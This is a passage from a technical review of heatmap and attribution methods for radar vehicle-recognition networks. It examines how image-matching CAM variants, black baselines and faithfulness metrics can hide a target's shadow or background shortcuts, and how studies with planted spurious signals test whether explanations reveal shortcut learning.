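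*SC-SM CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, puts similar feature maps into groups before multiplying them by the image, which made the method nearly twice as fast. The paper compares the highlighted areas with hand-drawn outlines of the targets in ten chips. The average overlap, measured as the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers, is 0.16 for Grad-CAM, 0.47 for Self-Matching CAM and 0.63 for SC-SM CAM.

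These figures show that the maps resemble the target, but not that they are faithful. Draelos and Carin reject this measure for explanations because it assumes that the network uses the object. If a network has learned a background shortcut, a correct map will score badly. *SC-SM CAM* reports that two of the earlier methods highlighted a "wrong" region in one chip, meaning a region away from the target. Whether that region was wrong as an explanation depends on what the network used.

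#### SCC-CAM

Cui and colleagues' SAR Clutter Characteristics CAM (SCC-CAM) leaves out the multiplication by the image and changes the weights instead. It works as follows:

1. Add weak random noise to the chip, with a distribution meant to resemble radar clutter.
2. Make the noise stronger until the network changes its answer.
3. For each feature map, calculate the relative change in its values between the original and the noisy chip.
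4. Scale these changes to a range from 0 to 1, use them as weights for the original feature maps, and add the maps up.

The reasoning is that features which change strongly just as the answer changes must have been important for the original answer. This is plausible, but the weight measures a feature's sensitivity to noise, not its effect on the class score. A feature that detects smooth dark areas would change as soon as noise fills the shadow, so it would get a high weight even if the network's answer did not depend on it.

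Cui and colleagues chose the noise so that the altered chips would keep the statistics of clutter. They model clutter brightness with a Rayleigh distribution and assume that adding Rayleigh noise gives another Rayleigh distribution, which is incorrect for brightness values. A Rayleigh distribution's standard deviation is always 52% of its mean, but the sum of two independent Rayleigh variables with the same mean has a standard deviation of only 37% of its mean. The noisy chips may therefore differ from the network's training images, as chips with black patches do.

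In the main test, Cui and colleagues kept only the highlighted area of 2,425 MSTAR chips, filled the rest with black and measured the average loss of confidence. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they counted gains in confidence as zero. A second score multiplies each loss by the share of the chip that is highlighted, to penalise large areas. They also retrained each network on highlighted areas only and tested it on unaltered chips. The table gives the results for SCC-CAM, with those for Score-CAM in brackets.

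| Network | Loss of confidence | Loss multiplied by area | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 57.2% (59.0%) | 4.8% (5.7%) | 76.0% (75.0%) |
| ResNet18 | 52.8% (55.9%) | 13.0% (14.6%) | 77.2% (75.3%) |
| Cui's small network | 42.1% (43.3%) | 1.5% (2.1%) | 81.2% (80.1%) |

SCC-CAM does better in every comparison, but mostly by a small margin. Even with the best maps, the networks lost about half their confidence when only the highlighted area remained, so that area alone was not enough to produce their usual output. They may have also relied on the surrounding clutter, as the strong interactions between target and clutter in Li's study would suggest, or the black fill may have lowered their confidence.

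The second score favours small highlights too strongly. A map that highlights a single pixel of a 128 by 128 pixel chip would score at most 0.006%, far better than any map in the table, but would explain nothing. Dividing the score by the loss does give a rough estimate of the highlighted area, about 8% of the chip for VGG16, 25% for ResNet18 and 4% for the small network. At a pixel spacing of 0.2 metres, a vehicle of 7 by 3 metres covers about 3% of the chip. ResNet18's maps must therefore include a good deal of shadow or ground, which agrees with the examples Cui and colleagues show.

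#### MS-CAM

*A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the newest variant, MS-CAM, which combines Self-Matching CAM with a separate weight for each feature-map cell. MS-CAM multiplies each cell by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero. It then multiplies the result by the radar image, as Self-Matching CAM does, and finally by an overall weight for the feature map, such as Grad-CAM's averaged gradient.

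The first step fixes the problem in the two-cell example, because the cell with a gradient of 0 drops out. In a standard ResNet50, though, all cells of a final feature map have the same gradient. Multiplying by it changes only the map's strength, which the later rescaling undoes. At the last layer, this step therefore does little more than discard feature maps that lower the class score. It can matter more in earlier layers, where gradients vary from cell to cell.

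Sun and colleagues tested MS-CAM with a ResNet50 on images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. The dataset has 1,000 images each of container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft. They compared maps from six methods by eye on 14 images. MS-CAM covered the targets more completely than Self-Matching CAM and showed less background noise. It also picked out details such as the pipes on oil tankers. The comparison doesn't test whether the network's output depends on the highlighted pixels, and it includes no MSTAR chips.

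They also tried to draw a box around each target by keeping only map values above a threshold. In one image, a threshold of 45% of the maximum worked well, but 30% included too much background. The best threshold differed between images. Any statement that a map "covers" the target or the clutter must also depend on the threshold, since the researcher's choice of threshold determines the highlighted area.

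Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some images, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the special way radar forms images. The network may also have used the background. Averaging the gradients causes no error at the last layer of a standard ResNet50, so Grad-CAM deserves at least some credence when it highlights the background.

### Whether matching makes a map more faithful

Multiplying a heatmap by the radar image strengthens it where the image is bright and weakens it where the image is dark, regardless of what the network has learned. Suppose the target, shadow and clutter each occupy one cell and contribute exactly 1, 1 and 2 to a class score. The target is four times as bright as the clutter, a typical ratio on MSTAR, and the shadow is almost black. Multiplying the contributions by brightness makes the target's value twice the clutter's and the shadow's almost zero.

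| Region | True share of the score | Brightness | Share of the map after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25% | 0.60 | 65% |
| Shadow | 25% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Clutter | 50% | 0.15 | 33% |

The multiplication changes the most important region from the clutter to the target. It also nearly removes the shadow, so a method of this kind is unsuitable for testing whether a network uses the shadow. Self-Matching CAM also rescales the feature maps individually before combining them, which loses the difference between strong and weak responses.

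A useful check of a heatmap method is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. A faithful heatmap should then change a great deal, because the network no longer recognises anything. Draelos and Carin note that some older methods failed this check, producing convincing heatmaps even with random weights. One of these methods multiplies gradients by the input image, and they attribute its failure to that multiplication. HiResCAM does not multiply by the input image, but Self-Matching CAM and MS-CAM do, so with random weights they would probably still outline a bright vehicle on dark ground.

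There is still a reasonable argument for matching. Each cell of the last feature map covers a large patch of the chip. If the network responds to strong echoes, the brightest pixels in that patch are a good guess at what caused the response, so the image can supply detail that the feature map has lost. But this works only if the network uses strong echoes, and on MSTAR the map is supposed to show whether it does.

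## Gradient-based maps and the problem of dark pixels

Multiplying a heatmap by the radar image favours bright echoes over the shadow, as Self-Matching CAM showed. Two widely used methods, input times gradient and integrated gradients, use a similar multiplication. Unlike class activation maps, they score every pixel of the chip separately, so in principle they can separate a vehicle from its shadow. But they give dark pixels scores near zero, so they are a poor test of whether a network uses the shadow.

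### From gradients to credit for each pixel

Plain gradient saliency, the oldest of these methods, uses the gradient of the class score f for each pixel instead of each feature-map cell. It takes the size of the gradient and ignores its sign:

saliency(i) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all 16,384 pixels of a 128-by-128 chip.

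A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss an input's importance where the score levels off. Suppose the score f depends only on the brightness x of one turret echo and stops rising at x = 0.5, so that f = 10 × min(x, 0.5). An echo of brightness 0.9 produces the full score of 5, but its gradient is zero because small changes in brightness don't change the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a similar example to show that plain gradients can give zero to the only input that matters.

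Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear network, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution. The turret echo still gets a score of zero, because its brightness of 0.9 is multiplied by a gradient of zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline image x′ and changes it in small steps until it becomes the chip. The method averages each pixel's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

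IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the chip, and a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. For the turret echo and a black baseline, the gradient is 10 over the first five ninths of the path and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is about 5.6, and multiplying it by the echo's brightness of 0.9 gives 5, which is the whole score.

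This result illustrates completeness, the property that the values of all pixels add up to the difference between the two scores:

Σᵢ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness lets an analyst add up the attributions of the pixels in a region and state the region's share of the difference. However, it holds for every baseline, including unsuitable ones, so it does not show that the shares are meaningful. If a network already gives a black baseline chip a high score for "D7", as Belloni's results suggest is possible, the map for a D7 chip accounts only for the rest of that chip's score.

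Shapley values are complete too, but the two methods can divide the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. The first input is smaller along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The two methods could therefore assign different shares to target and clutter when a network needs both, even with the same baseline.

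SAR studies also use three related methods. DeepLIFT runs the network on the chip and on a baseline, then passes the difference in output back through the layers in proportion to the differences in each neuron's inputs. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines. KernelSHAP hides random combinations of segments and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the altered chips so that the fit estimates Shapley values.

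### Why a black baseline hides the shadow

With a black baseline, x′ᵢ is zero and the formula becomes

IG(i) = xᵢ × (average gradient of pixel i).

If a target pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and a shadow pixel with a brightness of 0.02 have the same average gradient g, the target pixel's attribution is 0.9g and the shadow pixel's is 0.02g, one forty-fifth as much. A pixel with a brightness of zero gets zero attribution, however strongly the network responds to it.

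The shadow's size makes up for only a little of this. A box-shaped vehicle of 7 by 3 metres, 2.5 metres high and seen from the side at 15 degrees, casts a shadow with about three times its area. If the average brightness is 0.60 for the vehicle and 0.02 for the shadow, and gradients are equal everywhere, the whole shadow gets about a tenth of the vehicle's credit. At a pixel spacing of 0.2 metres, clutter with a brightness of 0.15 gets nearly seven times the vehicle's credit in total because it fills most of the chip, but the map would still show a bright vehicle on a dim background.

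The sign can also be wrong. Consider a network that recognises a vehicle type only by the contrast between the shadow and the ground, with

score = 10 × (mean clutter brightness − mean shadow brightness).

For a clutter brightness of 0.15 and a shadow brightness of 0.02, the score is 1.3. Any uniform baseline has a score of zero, so the integrated gradients attributions sum to 1.3 whichever uniform baseline is used.

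| Method | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, added up over the region | 10 | 10 |
| Input times gradient | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0.15 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 9.8 | −8.5 |

The darkness of the shadow raises this network's score, but with a black baseline the shadow gets a small negative value. The value is negative only because the shadow is slightly brighter than black, and a perfectly black shadow would raise the score a little more. A map that displays only positive values would omit the shadow and make the decision appear to depend on the ground.

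Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrate the problem on photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Objects of the same colour as the baseline disappear from the map, whichever constant colour is chosen. The paper notes that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, which represents missing information and should therefore get no credit. This reasoning fails for a radar shadow, because the absence of echoes is itself information. Medical images can have the same problem. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin cancer because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, and a black baseline would give dark lesions almost no importance.

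Input times gradient has no explicit baseline, but it also gives a black pixel zero because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value xᵢ. For some networks, it is identical to integrated gradients with a black baseline. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, cites a proof of this for nonnegatively homogeneous networks, in which doubling the brightness of the whole chip doubles every class score. The gradients of such a network stay the same along the path from black to the chip, so averaging them changes nothing. Many convolutional networks would have this property if they had no bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its results.

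All of this assumes that a pixel value of zero means black. Some software subtracts the average brightness before passing a chip to the network, so zero means medium grey. Shadow pixels then have negative values and can get substantial credit, while pixels of average brightness get none. If a study reports only a "zero baseline", readers can't tell which part of the chip its maps suppress.

### What other baselines assume

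Choosing a baseline means assuming that a particular image contains no information. The table gives the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ for a typical pixel in each region.

| Baseline | What stands for "nothing" | Target (0.90) | Clutter (0.15) | Shadow (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No echo | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| White | The strongest possible echo | −0.10 | −0.85 | −0.98 |
| Uniform grey of 0.15 | Open ground | 0.75 | 0 | −0.13 |
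| Uniform noise, on average | Random brightness | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.48 |
| Maximum distance | Black or white, whichever is farther | 0.90 | −0.85 | −0.98 |

A white baseline has the opposite fault to a black one and nearly removes the target from the attribution map. The maximum-distance baseline gives every region a large multiplier, but Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original image. For a SAR chip, it would resemble a negative, with a dark vehicle on white ground. Uniform noise weights the regions more evenly, but it looks nothing like a radar image.

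A blurred copy of the chip is another option. Its multipliers are large wherever a pixel differs from its neighbours, so a map would mark the shadow's outline and leave the inside empty. It would also emphasise the grain of the clutter, because random bright points differ strongly from their neighbours.

Centring the noise on the chip itself removes the multiplier's dependence on brightness, but the positive and negative noise then cancel out. In a linear network, every pixel's attribution would average zero, and any pattern in the map would come from chance. In a real network, only effects of the score's curvature would remain.

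Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use training images as baselines and average over them. Their method, called expected gradients, is

EG(i) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

On MSTAR, this method would still give the middle of the shadow little credit. The shadow always falls on the side away from the radar, so it covers roughly the same place in unrotated chips, and the method would mostly compare shadow with shadow. It would credit the edges, which vary with the shadow's length and shape. That is reasonable if the question is what distinguishes one vehicle type from another, because every vehicle has a shadow.

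Training chips are also a better baseline than a black image for detecting the background correlation. In Li's measurements, the ground around the ZSU was much darker than the ground around the BTR70. If a network recognises the ZSU partly by its dark ground, the ZSU score falls as the ground gets brighter. A black baseline would then give the ground negative credit, while training chips with brighter ground would correctly give it positive credit.

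Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline. For a SAR chip, a single map is weak evidence about the shadow, but comparing maps made with black and ground-level baselines would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

### Nine methods on six networks

The broadest comparison of these methods on vehicle chips is *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), by Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. They trained six networks on simulated SAMPLE chips and tested them on measured ones. Accuracy ranged from 87.3% for EfficientNet-B0 to 94.0% for VGG13. They applied nine attribution methods: saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP, deconvolution, occlusion and feature ablation. Deconvolution runs a network's feature maps backwards through its layers to the image. Feature ablation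 resembles occlusion but uses squares that do not overlap.

The maps covered 400 chips. The paper also gives the sample as 20 chips per class, which would make only 200 for ten classes.

Bauer and colleagues calculated four measures of the maps' quality and several localisation metrics, which show how much of a map falls inside a given region. They used default settings for the methods and metrics.

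| Metric | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Alter random sets of pixels and correlate each set's total attribution with the change in output | Higher is better |
| Average sensitivity | Alter the chip slightly several times and average the changes in the map | Lower is more stable |
| Sparseness | Calculate the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal weight and near 1 if a few have nearly all of it | Higher is more concise |
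| Random logit | Measure the similarity between the maps for the correct class and a random other class | Lower is better |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Find the chance that a random pixel inside the region has a higher value than one outside | 0.5 for a random map, 1 at best |
| Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) | Normalise the map and average its values inside the region | Higher means more weight on the region |
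| Relevance rank accuracy | For a region of n pixels, find the share of the n highest values that lie inside it | Higher means more weight on the region |
| Information gain | Compare the map's values inside the region with those of a random map, on a logarithmic scale | Higher means more weight on the region |

The quality measures did not identify a best method. The maps for MnasNet, a small network designed for mobile devices, had some of the worst faithfulness correlation scores for most methods but scored much better with input times gradient. Deconvolution seemed faithful only for the two EfficientNets, while feature ablation seemed faithful for all six networks. Saliency had low faithfulness but high sparseness for every network.

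Some of these differences probably come from the metric. Feature ablation and faithfulness correlation both alter pixels and record the change in output, so a high score for feature ablation is unsurprising. Saliency discards the sign of the gradient, so its values cannot track an output that rises after some pixel changes and falls after others.

#### VGG16 and MnasNet

To measure localisation, Bauer and colleagues automatically segmented the target and shadow. The VGG16 maps highlighted mainly the target, with an almost perfect AUC. For MnasNet, the target also scored higher than the shadow, but the difference was less clear. Bauer and colleagues conclude that VGG16 relies more on the target than MnasNet does.

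The high target scores alone are weak evidence, because a map that copied the brightness of the chip, without any network, would have an AUC close to 1 for the target and close to 0 for the shadow. Many of the nine methods use a black baseline, so their maps automatically contain some of this pattern. The segmentation adds to the problem because it finds the target with CFAR, which also selects bright pixels.

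The difference between the two networks is more informative, since both sets of maps share these biases, but noise could also cause it. Bauer and colleagues observed that larger networks tended to produce cleaner maps, and VGG16 has 134 million parameters while MnasNet has 0.8 million. Random noise moves the AUC of every region towards 0.5, so target and shadow would look more alike in the noisier maps even if both networks used them equally.

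The localisation analysis leaves out the clutter, so it cannot show whether the networks learned a background shortcut. They also had less opportunity to learn one than networks trained on measured MSTAR chips, because SAMPLE's simulations assume flat, empty ground. The VGG16 result therefore does not contradict the large clutter shares that Li and Peng measured.

For the M35 truck, all nine VGG16 maps marked the same bright point at the tip of the vehicle. Such agreement is more convincing when it includes saliency and deconvolution, which do not multiply by pixel brightness. In general, though, nine similar maps amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. When Bauer and colleagues grouped the methods by information gain, related methods fell into the same groups.

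#### The advice on shadows

Bauer and colleagues warn that methods with a black baseline assign no influence to the shadow, and that claims about shadows need care. They recommend deconvolution, saliency and input times gradient instead. The warning is right, but input times gradient should not be recommended, because it also assigns zero influence to black pixels by construction. In the contrast example, it produces exactly the same values as integrated gradients with a black baseline.

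Sundararajan and colleagues show that deconvolution and saliency can both assign zero attribution to an input that changes the output. Saliency is still the more useful check for a shadow, because a large gradient there shows that small changes in the shadow alter the score. A small gradient would not rule out that the network uses the shadow.

### A map on the target is not necessarily faithful

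Researchers sometimes judge a map by whether it highlights the vehicle. *Investigating the saliency of SAR image chips* (2020) starts from the expectation that well-trained networks focus on the labelled object and ignore the background. Whether networks trained on MSTAR do this is disputed.

A localisation metric measures how well a map matches a mask of the vehicle, whereas faithfulness is how well the map reflects the evidence the network uses. If a network takes half its evidence from the clutter, a correct map puts half its weight there and scores poorly on localisation, while a map that shows only the vehicle scores perfectly but is wrong. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same objection to using annotations in place of the evidence inside the network. Bauer and colleagues also do not use localisation to test a map's quality. They use it to interpret maps, which is sound only if other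 evidence shows that the maps are faithful.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, separated localization from faithfulness in an experiment on 3,064 brain scans. They trained one network normally and another with an extra objective that kept its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. Both identified the tumour type with about 94% accuracy. The extra objective raised the share of the maps' weight inside the tumour outlines from 11.2% to 18.0%.

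The faithfulness tests were inconclusive. In an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability, the score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. In a deletion test, which removes pixels in the same order, it worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removed whole segments, gave 0.57 for both networks. Earlier work had shown that features outside the tumour can predict its type, so this dataset resembles MSTAR in that respect. Maps that lie mostly outside the tumour may therefore be partly correct.

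### Stability on urban radar images

Su, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification*, compared eight attribution methods on OpenSARUrban, a set of satellite radar images of ten kinds of urban area in 21 Chinese cities. They trained one ResNet101 for each of two polarisations, VH and VV, which differ in the orientation of the radio waves the satellite receives. The networks reached 83.4% and 84.4% accuracy. Their main measure for comparing the methods was max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map after a slight change to the image, so lower values are better.

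| Method | VH | VV |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| Deconvolution | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| Input times gradient | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| Saliency | 0.138 | 0.153 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.494 |

Guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, passes only non-negative gradients back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

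Su and colleagues conclude that occlusion gives the most reliable explanations, though with little detail. "Most stable" would be more accurate, because a map that was the same for every image would have a perfect max-sensitivity of zero and explain nothing. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage on this measure, because it covers squares of 15 by 15 pixels, which small changes to individual pixels barely affect.

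Other results also show that a stable map can be a poor one. Deconvolution was more stable than saliency, but Su and colleagues judged it the least interpretable method by eye. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, maps of random numbers were more stable on average than those from all five real methods on two of three remote sensing datasets. That paper also recommends testing stability with noise like that found in the images. In radar images this is mainly speckle, which multiplies the brightness, so it would hardly change a shadow.

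The same paper tested ten metrics by checking whether their results stayed similar after small disturbances and changed after large ones. On a scale up to 1, the two stability metrics scored 0.79 and 0.68, the two faithfulness metrics 0.60 and 0.56, and the two localisation metrics 0.52 and 0.51. The localisation metrics scored low mainly because a single type of land often filled a whole image in the optical data used. In a SAR chip, the vehicle fills only a small part, but clutter fills about 87% of the chip in the earlier example, so even a random map would have a relevance rank accuracy of about 87% for clutter.

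The sparseness measure favours concentrated maps even when the evidence is spread out. For a picture full of forest, a map that highlighted all the trees evenly scored 0.08, while a map concentrated on a small area scored 0.47. Faithfulness correlations become unreliable when many parts of an image contain the same information, since removing a few of them barely changes the output. MSTAR's clutter is redundant in this way, so a map that correctly shows a background shortcut could score badly on both measures.

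### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Researchers have not agreed on a test of faithfulness that could settle these comparisons. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with each other, and that a method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. They recommend reporting several metrics and where their results differ.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces much of this disagreement to differences in what an explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the highlighted features are removed, while sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those features remain.

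Suppose a network gives a tank 6 points if either its turret echo or dark ground is visible, and 2 more if its shadow is visible. One map highlights the turret and another highlights the shadow. Hiding the turret doesn't change the score, because the dark ground is still visible, while hiding the shadow lowers it by 2 points, so comprehensiveness favours the shadow map. The turret alone scores 6 points and the shadow alone scores 2, so sufficiency favours the turret map. Both metrics describe the network correctly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between them should depend on how the explanation will be used. For checking whether a network would fail on different ground, a test that changes the clutter is more relevant than one that keeps only the highlighted pixels.

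The fill used in the test is another source of disagreement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a network that classifies breast scans. Lower scores are better, and the table includes a random ranking of the image patches for comparison.

| Replacement for deleted patches | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
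| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| None, patches removed inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is hardly better than chance and HiResCAM is slightly worse. Grad-CAM is clearly better than chance with the other three procedures. HiResCAM is clearly better than chance only when patches are filled with the lowest value in the scan or removed inside the network, since its small lead with white patches is within the margin of error. Poolpol and colleagues prefer to remove patches inside the network, but this works only for transformers, which process an image as separate patches, so the convolutional networks common in SAR work still need a fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred fills, which reduces the influence of any one fill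 but can hide disagreement between them.

Picard and colleagues show that, even for a linear network, what a deletion test does to pixels can determine which attribution method performs best. If the test replaces pixels with zero, removing a pixel changes the network's score by its weight times its brightness. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion then all give the best possible ranking. If the test instead adds uniform noise to each pixel, the average change depends only on the weight, and plain saliency gives the best ranking.

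For a SAR chip, therefore, a test that fills pixels with black has the same fault as a map with a black baseline. Painting a shadow pixel black changes its brightness by only 0.02, so the score barely changes and the pixel appears unimportant, as it does in the map. Saliency can give the shadow a high value, and would then do badly on this test even if the network used the shadow. Filling the shadow to match the brightness of the surrounding ground would change it enough to test its importance.

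## Whether attribution maps find a shortcut that is known to be there

Faithfulness tests that alter the chip depend on the pixel values used as fill, so researchers have also tried altering the network. One test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether its attribution maps change. Another trains the network to rely on a cue planted in the images and checks whether the maps mark it. The best-documented experiments used X-rays and photographs, so their results may not fully apply to SAR.

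### Randomising the weights

The simplest check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed such checks. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) reports that several studies, including the 2018 paper, found that some methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly respond to the weights of the layers closest to the output.

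The higher layers determine which features count towards which class, so a map that ignores them cannot explain why a network classified a target as "T72" rather than "BMP2". Such a map may still look stable, so guided backpropagation's second place for stability in Su's test on urban radar images does not show that its maps explain the network's classifications.

Passing the check proves only that a map depends on the network's weights. A method that calculated exact contributions and then swapped those of target and clutter would pass, even though its maps would be wrong for every chip.

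Failing a test with randomized weights is not always conclusive either, at least when people compare the maps by eye. Input times gradient is exact for a linear network, even one with random weights. Its map would still outline the vehicle, and that would be correct, because the random network's output depends most on bright pixels. To test whether maps reveal a shortcut, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know.

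### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo and colleagues built such networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, every pre-puberty X-ray might carry the tag.

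To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score,

score = P( f(x with signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ),

where f(x) is the network's answer for a clean image x and j is the class that carried the signal in training. If a network assigns 100 clean X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a signal. A "normal" network had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

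They then compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The spurious network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal |
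| Unknown signal | The spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal | The user gets no hint that anything is wrong |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal networks' maps of an image with the signal | The normal network appears to use the signal too |
| False alarm, ideal map | The normal network's map of an image with the signal, and the ideal map | The normal network appears to use the signal |

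The results for bone age, averaged over five networks per condition, are typical of the three tasks. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Unknown tag | Unknown blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur | False alarm, ideal map, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
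| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when a spurious network saw a tagged image. Guided backpropagation did best, although it belongs to the class of methods that respond poorly to the higher layers. The last column helps explain its success, since it also marked the tag most strongly in networks that did not use the tag.

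The difference between the first and last columns matters more than either figure alone, because a user has to tell the two kinds of network apart. It ranges from 0.09 to 0.21 for bone age, from 0.01 to 0.13 for knees, and from −0.05 to 0.07 for dogs. With plain gradients, the dog networks that ignored the tag produced maps closer to the ideal "tag" map than the networks that relied on it. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence of a shortcut in that task.

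The unknown-signal results are harder to interpret. All methods except guided backpropagation scored 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag across the three tasks, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule, so the maps of spurious and normal networks differed on clean images. But two normal networks from different training runs would also produce somewhat different maps, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with. A difference on clean images also doesn't show what the missing signal looks like.

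#### Why the blur was hard to find

Across all tasks and methods, the known-signal measure was between 0.47 and 0.88 for the tag but only between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blur. Even an analyst who knew about the blur would have had trouble confirming it from these maps.

The measure may account for part of the gap. The ideal map for a blurred background is one large, evenly filled area. A gradient map is usually grainy, so it can put most of its weight on the background and still differ greatly from the ideal map. Adding up the weight in the region would have been a fairer test. An appendix also reports values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the bone-age networks trained on blur, under an undefined abbreviation. If that measure is the comparison with the ideal map, as its name suggests, these values contradict the low figures. The finding that maps miss a blurred background is plausible, but less well supported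 than the finding of false alarms.

#### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

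| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The maps made participants more cautious about the spurious network, but their median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the network. A concept score measures how strongly a class score responds to a feature that the user defines with example images, such as a set of tagged X-rays. Concept scores produced fewer false alarms than the maps but also performed poorly on the blur. A SAR researcher could define "dark ground" this way, but someone would first have to suspect that the network uses it.

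### Whether brightness attracts attribution

The false alarms suggest that a feature may appear in a map because it stands out in the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this idea with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They overlaid a light, translucent watermark in three ways:

- on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helped to predict the class;
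- on half of each, so that it carried no information about the class;
- on no training images at all.

Each of the three settings had 25 convolutional networks, five trained on each of five random splits of the data. The networks in the first setting learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, was 0.92 on images with the same correlation but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks in the second setting had an AUROC of about 0.89 on all test sets.

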